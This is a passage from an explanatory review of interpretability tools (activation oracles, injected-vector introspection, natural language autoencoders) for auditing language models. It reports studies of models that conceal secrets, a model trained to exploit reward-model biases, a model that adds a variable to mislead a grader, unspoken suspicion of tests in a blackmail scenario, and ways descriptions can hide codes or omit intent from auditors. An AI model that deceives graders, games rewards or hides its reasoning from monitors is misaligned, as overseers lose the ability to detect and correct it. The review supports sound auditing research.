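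Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models play the game Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word that it never says and that doesn't appear in the prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Another model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. Methods that only converse with the model, for example by getting it to complete "The secret is…", did better than the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

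An oracle can also get the right answer in a way that is less useful to an auditor. It may reconstruct the text around an activation, as inversion does, and then answer from that text as any reader would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that LatentQA's questions encourage this because they are about details of a prompt and not the model's own reasoning. To replace those questions, they had a language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations.

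These questions and three smaller changes raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles often invent details. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that reason in vectors, because an auditor can often learn the same thing about other models by reading their written reasoning.

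### Asking the receiver what it received

An auditor could ask the receiver about the vector instead of using a separate verbaliser. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can report an injected vector, in experiments that first appeared in 2025. He used vectors for known concepts so that he could check the answers. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread".

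Each trial began with an explanation that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. The prompt then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" In injection trials, the software added the concept vector at one layer, from just before the question through the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about bread, for example, could have inferred the concept from its own words.

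Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. In one of the stranger failures, the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

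The explanation at the start of the prompt also helped a good deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the concept.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with published weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two of the largest such models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the smaller Gemma-3-27B, with and without the internal direction that makes it refuse requests. Noticing an injection turned out to be easier than naming it:

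| Model | Study | Noticed an injection | Also named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
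| Gemma-3-27B without refusal | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, partly because Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers and each study chose its own layers and strengths.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. These guesses had little to do with the injected concepts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. In Gemma, detecting an injection and naming the concept also depended on largely separate mechanisms in different layers.

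Even whether models can detect an injection is disputed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in the small model Llama-3.1-8B, an injection raised the score for "yes" as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as on questions about the injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models had to say whether their text, their activations or neither had been changed, and they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an anomaly still counts as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into an answer.

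Whether this counts as introspection hardly matters for auditing. A receiver in a latent communication system gets injected vectors all the time, so the answer "something is unusual" would give an auditor very little information, and a wrong guess such as "apple" would mislead her. The receiver's internal probabilities would be more useful to her than its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that these probabilities can reveal an injection even when the model's written answer is that there was none.

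Asking a model about its own intentions is also risky because an injected vector can change its answer. Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to say the answer was intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no such effect. A sender that can inject vectors into a receiver might therefore give it an idea that the receiver later reports as its own.

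### Rebuilding an activation from its description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which don't need questions with known answers. An NLA turns an activation into a passage of English, then rebuilds the activation from that passage alone. A sparse autoencoder works the same way but uses a list of features instead of English.

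An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces a vector ĥ.

The verbaliser's prompt contains a request to describe a vector and a special token marking where the vector goes. The software rescales h and replaces that token's embedding with it. If h comes from layer 40, the reconstructor has only the model's first 40 layers. The reconstructor takes the description as input, and a trained linear map with an added constant converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into ĥ.

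Training tries to make ĥ close to h. The loss is the average squared distance between them, over many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ]

The software first rescales every activation to length 1. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

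FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Suppose guessing the average activation every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and reconstructing activations from their descriptions gives 0.15. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect.

A description with an error of 0.15 could still omit something important. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, "not" caused a 31% shift, which is a squared distance of about 0.10 for a vector of length 1. If a negation caused a shift of that size here, a description could omit it and still reach the average score in this example.

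### Summaries first, then trial and error

Untrained copies can't do either job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation in place of a token embedding. They therefore warm-started both copies with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

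Claude was asked for the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and for what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. Its summaries were guesses from the text, since it never received the activations. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The rest of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the more successful ones more likely. For the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, each step works as follows:

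1. The software collects a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the description's reward is higher the closer this vector is to the original.
4. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like those with high rewards.
5. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, with the original activations as the correct answers.

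By the end of training, the FVE had reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each equal gain takes more training steps than the one before, because the FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

### Why the loss doesn't require readable English

The loss measures only the distance between vectors. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "copper lantern seven" whenever an activation concerned deleting files, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into the right vector. The loss would be low, but the description would be useless to a person. The verbaliser could also copy the source text, from which the reconstructor could recompute much of the activation. A person could read that, but would learn nothing about how the model had interpreted the text.

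Private codes are a practical concern because, in early experiments without the warm start, some runs turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start makes the verbaliser begin training with English descriptions. A KL penalty, which in this kind of training usually discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point, helps keep them in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden encoding in the finished descriptions, but they expect enough further training to produce it eventually. The length limit prevents the verbaliser from copying a long context in full, though it sometimes quotes sentences from it.

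A readable description can also score well without being a good one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models, had already found something similar. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Evidence that descriptions are accurate therefore has to come from something other than the loss.

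### Checking descriptions against known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests for which they knew the right answer. In one, a model read about 30 multiple-choice questions with one option marked in each. The mark was always on the correct answer or always on a wrong one, and the test was whether the descriptions revealed which. On all five tests and for three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, although the loss never rewarded this directly. Some gains were modest. On one classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

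These tests compare one stage of training with another. They don't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader would miss, because a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all of them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, address this with three questions about a text's author or origin: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B each question in 32 wordings, giving it either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text.

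For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Its activations seem to have contained information that it couldn't or wouldn't state when asked. However, the verbaliser is a further-trained copy of Qwen, and some of the improvement may come from things it inferred that the activations don't contain. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions.

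More training didn't always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that training had replaced useful information with information that helped the reconstructor more. An auditor therefore can't assume that the verbaliser with the higher FVE gives more useful descriptions.

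Descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's native language. Anthropic's researchers then searched the training data and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language.

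In this case, the NLA had one advantage over an oracle, because its verbaliser was given no hint that the user might be Russian. An auditor who asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests the answer, and the oracle could agree without finding any sign of that belief in the activation.

### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

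The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one vector from the other:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activation at the end of the first line. Because Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, errors they share should cancel. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". At high enough strengths "rabbit" disappeared, but some of the new lines were clumsy or broke down. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme.

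Adding a vector for "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. It is based on a case in which Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. The model used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions of its activations presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning. An auditor would want to find this kind of purpose, but the descriptions alone can't prove that the model had it.

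In a simpler test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at a single token, computed Δ as before, and added it at that token. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector of the same kind.

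The edited text didn't name a number to write, so the result is harder to explain as a push towards particular words. It is therefore better evidence than the rhyme result that the description reflected something the model used to make its choice. But the result is fragile. According to an appendix to the same paper, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

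### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic uses NLAs to check whether models believe they are being tested without saying so. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but an NLA description of one of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

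Nobody can look up what the model really believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether mentions of a test became more or less common when they should. For each conversation, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as suspicious if any of the 50 referred to a test. They made three comparisons:

- Real tests were more often suspicious than ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.
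- Adding a vector associated with being in a test raised the rate on all six tests where they tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.
- When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on each. Several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Seven of the 16 tests in the first comparison had rates above 5% even though the models never wrote that they suspected a test. The three comparisons agree, so the descriptions are unlikely to be arbitrary. But each comparison might also change how strongly the *concept* of a test is present, which is different from the model believing that a test is under way. The vector in the second comparison came from prompts stating that the model was in a test, so a verbaliser that recognised only the concept would respond to it too. Chalmers draws this distinction between finding a concept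 in a system and finding the system's attitude to it.

The rates are also relative measures, so a rate of 16% doesn't mean a 16% degree of belief. On the blackmail test, the models wrote about their suspicions more often than the descriptions mentioned them. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a suspicion that appears in only a few places.

### An audit for a hidden motive

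The experiment closest to a full audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 preferences supposedly common to reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

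The auditor was an AI agent built on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover both the odd habits and the reason for them, which was that the audited model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. With an NLA and no access to the model's training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for studying the model's internals. In a typical win, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the model's activations and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases".

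This is a real advance for an auditor who starts with only a vague suspicion, though the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The NLA also had an advantage. It was never trained on the invented documents itself, but it began as a copy of the misbehaving model, which had been. The verbaliser may therefore have drawn part of its explanation from that earlier training, prompted by an activation that contained much less information. Copying the suspect model is a sensible way to run an audit, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what a particular activation contains.

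Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to models the NLAs hadn't been trained on. These models conceal a word in the Taboo game. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from theirs and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, put the feature directions of sparse autoencoders into a verbaliser and sometimes got passable labels. They call this test very unscientific, but it is interesting because a feature direction, like many message vectors, isn't the activation of any particular text.

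The layer an NLA reads can determine what it detects. In the audit of the misbehaving Haiku, the successful NLA read activations from just before the model's midpoint. The output of NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often included individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting reward models. Someone auditing a single model can try several layers, or use an NLA like Bazzani and Mossing's that reads many at once. For a message like Ramesh and Li's, the system's designers choose the layer, so an auditor who has only the message can't try another.

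## When a fluent translation is wrong

Verbalisers write false descriptions in the same confident English as true ones. A description can fail an auditor in four ways, and each needs a different check. Suppose a planning model is asked to free disk space and plans to delete the backups. The auditor gives one of the model's activations to a verbaliser.

| Fault | Possible description | How to detect the fault |
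|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | "A plan to delete the customer database on Friday", though no such database exists | Compare the claim with known facts |
| Guessing from context | "A plan to free disk space", which the verbaliser inferred from the request and would have written whatever the planner had decided | Compare the description with the answer of a model that has only the text |
| Omission | "Routine server maintenance", with no mention of deletion | Look for the deletion with another method, such as a probe |
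| Hidden code | "A calm, orderly task", where the reconstructor has learned that "calm" stands for deletion | Reword the description and rebuild the activation from it |

A guess from context can be true, so comparing it with the facts won't expose it. An omission leaves no false sentence to find.

### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation in NLA descriptions using claims about the text that a model was reading, because those claims can be checked against the text. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and judged whether the passage supported them. A substantial share of the claims were false. In a similar check on NLAs at different stages of training, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant.

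Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Most false claims, like this one, were at least loosely related to the passage.

Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the other nine. An auditor could run the same check on Interlat's full-length message, but not on Ramesh and Li's single activation.

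The reconstructor can also be used to check claims in the description. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual passages were noisy, so this is only a weak check on any single claim.

One case from Anthropic's safety tests shows why the surrounding tokens matter. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. Some descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer, not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a mismatch, not planning to deceive. A separate method, which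 traces the internal features behind an answer, indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. An auditor who had only that activation would have seen the reference to deception without the evidence that made it less alarming.

These error rates are for claims about the input text, so they don't show how often a verbaliser is wrong about a model's plans or beliefs. Those matter more to an auditor, but nobody can look them up to check the verbaliser's claims.

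### Better reconstructions with more false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) found that training can make confabulation worse. The researchers retrained NLAs on three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model compared each description with its source text and marked every claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. In a separate test, the judge answered questions about the source using only the description.

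An index that combined the share of contradicted or unsupported claims with the number of writing faults rose with FVE (correlation 0.78–0.96, depending on the model). The descriptions also became more useful during the same training. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported, but the judge could still use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

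In one example, the source text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name variously as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the subject is right, and "Ellzell" has the same ending as "Grizzell". Training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, and a wrong name that resembles the right one may help it.

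Lek and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the source text neither stated nor implied it, so even a correct report that a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would be unsupported. Their results therefore don't show that three-quarters of an NLA's claims about a model's thoughts are false. With further training, Anthropic's researchers found a flat rate of false claims, while Lek and colleagues found a rising rate of unsupported ones. Differences in models and grading may explain this. Further training didn't reduce confabulation in either study, so an auditor can't expect a better reconstruction to mean a more truthful description.

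### A code in ordinary English

If a verbaliser's descriptions contained information hidden in their wording or the order of their points, rewriting them should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the reconstructor rewritten descriptions and measured the change in FVE. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

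Two other rewrites lowered it much more. One removed contradictions from the description, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. The drop from these rewrites may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a drop because both rewrites remove information, and they don't consider it clear evidence of a code.

That explanation is convincing for the summaries but less so for the contradictions. If three incompatible names together help the reconstructor find the right activation, it is getting information from them that a person wouldn't. A person would conclude that at least two were wrong and have no way to combine them.

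The rewriting tests also can't detect a code that depends on what a sentence is about. Suppose the verbaliser mentioned Korean history whenever an activation concerned deleting files. The reference to Korea would survive paraphrasing, shuffling and translation, so the reconstructor could still use it. Comparing the description with the source text would expose this code, but a latent step has no source text of its own.

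### When the text would have been enough

A verbaliser might answer correctly from the input text and its own general knowledge, without finding anything else in the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain earlier successes. They call information about a model privileged if it can be obtained from the model's internals but not by prompting it.

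One study tested Patchscopes and a verbaliser trained with LatentQA on six sets of factual questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, the same underlying model received the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verbaliser and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the trained verbaliser scored 61%, the text-only model 68% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions therefore isn't evidence of privileged information.

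The researchers next showed that a verbaliser could get the text it needed from the activations. They trained an inverter to recover the input from Llama's activations at layer 15, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary Llama model. When the inverter had the activations of every token, this two-step method did about as well as the trained verbaliser on most question sets. On currencies, for example, it scored 82% and the verbaliser scored 79%.

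To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target model on their biographies. In one version, each person's country and tastes matched the stereotypes their name suggested, and the trained verbaliser named the country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled these attributes among the people, its score fell to 3%. With made-up names and attributes, both verbalisers scored zero on every question. Given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, verbalisers gave the stereotypical answers more often than the ones the model had learned.

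In another test, the verbaliser had learned about the made-up people but the target model hadn't. The trained verbaliser still gave the "right" attributes 12–45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Some of the verbaliser's failures may have occurred because the target model's activations contained little easily readable information about the attributes. After the researchers had taught both models about the made-up people, a linear probe trained on those activations recovered the attributes only 18–38% of the time, about as often as the trained verbaliser.

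The cross-model test is the most worrying for latent communication, because an auditor may not be able to copy the sender. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbaliser on activations from Llama, and it scored 0–20% on the six sets of questions, compared with 41–84% for a verbaliser built from Llama itself. Patchscopes did badly in both cases when limited to one pair of layers. These tests used 8-billion-parameter models, so a stronger verbaliser might transfer better.

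### Secrets that aren't in the text

The best reply to this objection comes from cases where the text doesn't contain the answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used the Taboo game, in which researchers train each model to conceal a word. They took activations from the end of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the model had written anything. All twenty models got the same prompts, so anyone who saw only the prompt could only guess the word. Four oracles named the secret word in 17–65% of samples, which means they must have used information in the activations that wasn't in the prompt.

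However, Taboo may be unusually easy because each model's extra training centres on one common word, which could leave a strong trace in most of its activations. The invented biographies, by contrast, contained many facts, some expressed in words absent from the verbaliser's training data.

Bauer and colleagues designed AObench, a set of tests for oracles, to limit "text inversion", their term for answering from reconstructed text. In one task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. So activations can add something to the text, although the oracle needed many of them and still scored low.

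Bauer and colleagues also scored the oracles for vagueness, because an oracle can avoid false details by giving answers too general to check. Their changes to the training improved the original oracle's score from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Their new training questions encouraged more specific claims, which also gave the oracle more opportunities to be wrong.

How much the objection matters depends on whether the auditor already has the prompt. Li and colleagues assume that an investigator has the input text and gains nothing from recovering it. But an auditor who intercepts a message without access to the sender's context would find it useful to learn that the message concerned backups, even if the verbaliser had only reconstructed the prompt. If she already has the prompt, she wants to know what the sender concluded from it, and a verbaliser that only guesses from the prompt doesn't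 help her.

### An intent worth one per cent

An NLA can omit the sender's intent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Suppose an activation h encodes a yes-or-no intent along a single direction d, and that nothing else varies along d:

h = r + s·a·d

Here s is +1 for yes and −1 for no, each equally likely, d has length 1, a is the strength of the signal, and r is everything else. If a description leaves out the intent, the reconstructor's best guess for s is 0, and the squared error rises by a². Let V be the total variance of the activations. If the intent accounts for 1% of it, then a² = 0.01V and

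change in FVE = −a²/V = −0.01

With V = 0.5 and an error of 0.15, dropping the intent raises the error to 0.155 and lowers the FVE from 0.70 to 0.69. A probe that measured the activation along d would still identify the intent every time.

Omitting a rare intent lowers the FVE even less. If only one activation in 100 encodes a yes, with the same distance between yes and no, the variance from the intent falls from a² to about 0.04a², and omitting it lowers the FVE by about 0.0004. An auditor checking for an occasional bad purpose is looking for this kind of rare signal.

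The loss can also fail to reward information that isn't small at all. Lek and colleagues prove that, for activations of length 1, the lowest expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average is (0, 0) both with and without it. The lowest error is 2 in both cases, so the verbaliser gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

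Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA as a remedy. Its reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and must remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out vertical answers that the noisy copy alone might allow. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims and writing faults. It still rewards descriptions that help predict the activation, whether or not they are true, so it could also reward unsupported wording.

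### Oracles that learn not to report

Training an oracle on the sender's own activations can cause omissions. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from each concealing model.

The result was clearest for models that had trained only on the game and gave hints about their word. The oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret, 35%. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, and all the oracles were less accurate on those models.

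The hints could have given some words away, so the 94% may not all be privileged information. But the original oracle did well even when the concealing model wrote uninformative text. Probes could also find the hidden word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to those oracles' middle and later layers, which turn the activations they receive into an answer. Plausibly, the oracles learned to ignore the hidden word because it was present in almost all the training activations but rarely relevant to the correct answer.

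This is a problem for auditors because Li and colleagues' results suggest that a verbaliser works better when it shares the sender's knowledge. Anthropic's successful audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 also used an NLA that began as a copy of the misbehaving model. An auditor could use two verbalisers, one built from the sender and one from an earlier version of it, and investigate where their descriptions differ.

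In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether something closer to a belief would be left out. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its written reasoning. When a prompt identified it as a model with this habit, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on a standard multiple-choice test and 14.8% of its answers in ordinary conversations.

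Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to label each answer, then tried to predict the label from earlier activations using ten probes, 22 ways of projecting activations onto words, and activation oracles. They built all of these from the original model, without information about the symbol. None predicted the label reliably. They argue that this should have been easy, because the model relied on obvious signs such as exam-style wording. But the symbol is only a stand-in for recognising a test, so these methods may have failed partly because the model had learned a narrower rule about exam questions.

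Some omissions come from reading the wrong layer. In Torrielli and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle named the secret word 6% of the time from activations halfway through the model and 41% of the time from three-quarters of the way through. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results from Qwen3-8B at 62% of its depth, and did better with five neighbouring layers. In the earlier Haiku result, the motive appeared only near the midpoint. Together, these results suggest that no single layer is best for every model and question.

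### How sure the oracle should be

An auditor could tolerate many errors if she knew which answers to trust. An oracle's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle:

- The probability that the oracle gave to the words of its answer.
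- The share of twenty sampled answers that agreed.
- A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote when asked how confident it was.
- The oracle's probabilities for five labels, from "very low" to "very high".
- The oracle's probabilities for each of the 20 possible secret words.

The oracle's written confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle wrote 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. Agreement between samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. With Qwen3.6-27B, the written confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

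Choosing from the list of 20 words separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly for every oracle, and in the best case it more than doubled accuracy. When an oracle writes freely, a generic word such as "secret" can take probability away from the correct answer. Without a list, agreement between samples gives the best-calibrated confidence, and five known secret words are enough to tune it. With more labelled examples, adjusting the probability of the answer works about as well and needs one sample instead of twenty.

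On the same game, Bauer and colleagues drew ten samples for each question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

An oracle may also have useful information that its yes-or-no answers don't show. Bauer and colleagues tested their original oracle on detecting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But when they ranked cases by the oracle's internal score for "yes" relative to "no", a sycophantic case ranked above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

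These checks help most when the auditor already knows the possible answers. Given a list of intents, an oracle has to choose one even if the real intent isn't on the list. Without a list, agreement between repeated answers shows only that the oracle is consistent, and a blind spot could make it give the same wrong answer every time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

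### How much can be put into words

Some of an activation's contents may be hard for any model to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026, looked for the part that Claude models can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model writes at that point and later, averaged over 1,000 texts. With W and norm as in the logit lens, it computes

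lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where the matrix J is the average effect of a change in h on the model's final-layer activations. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

The lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, to approximate an activation as closely as possible. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. For vectors representing single concepts, the median was 6–7%.

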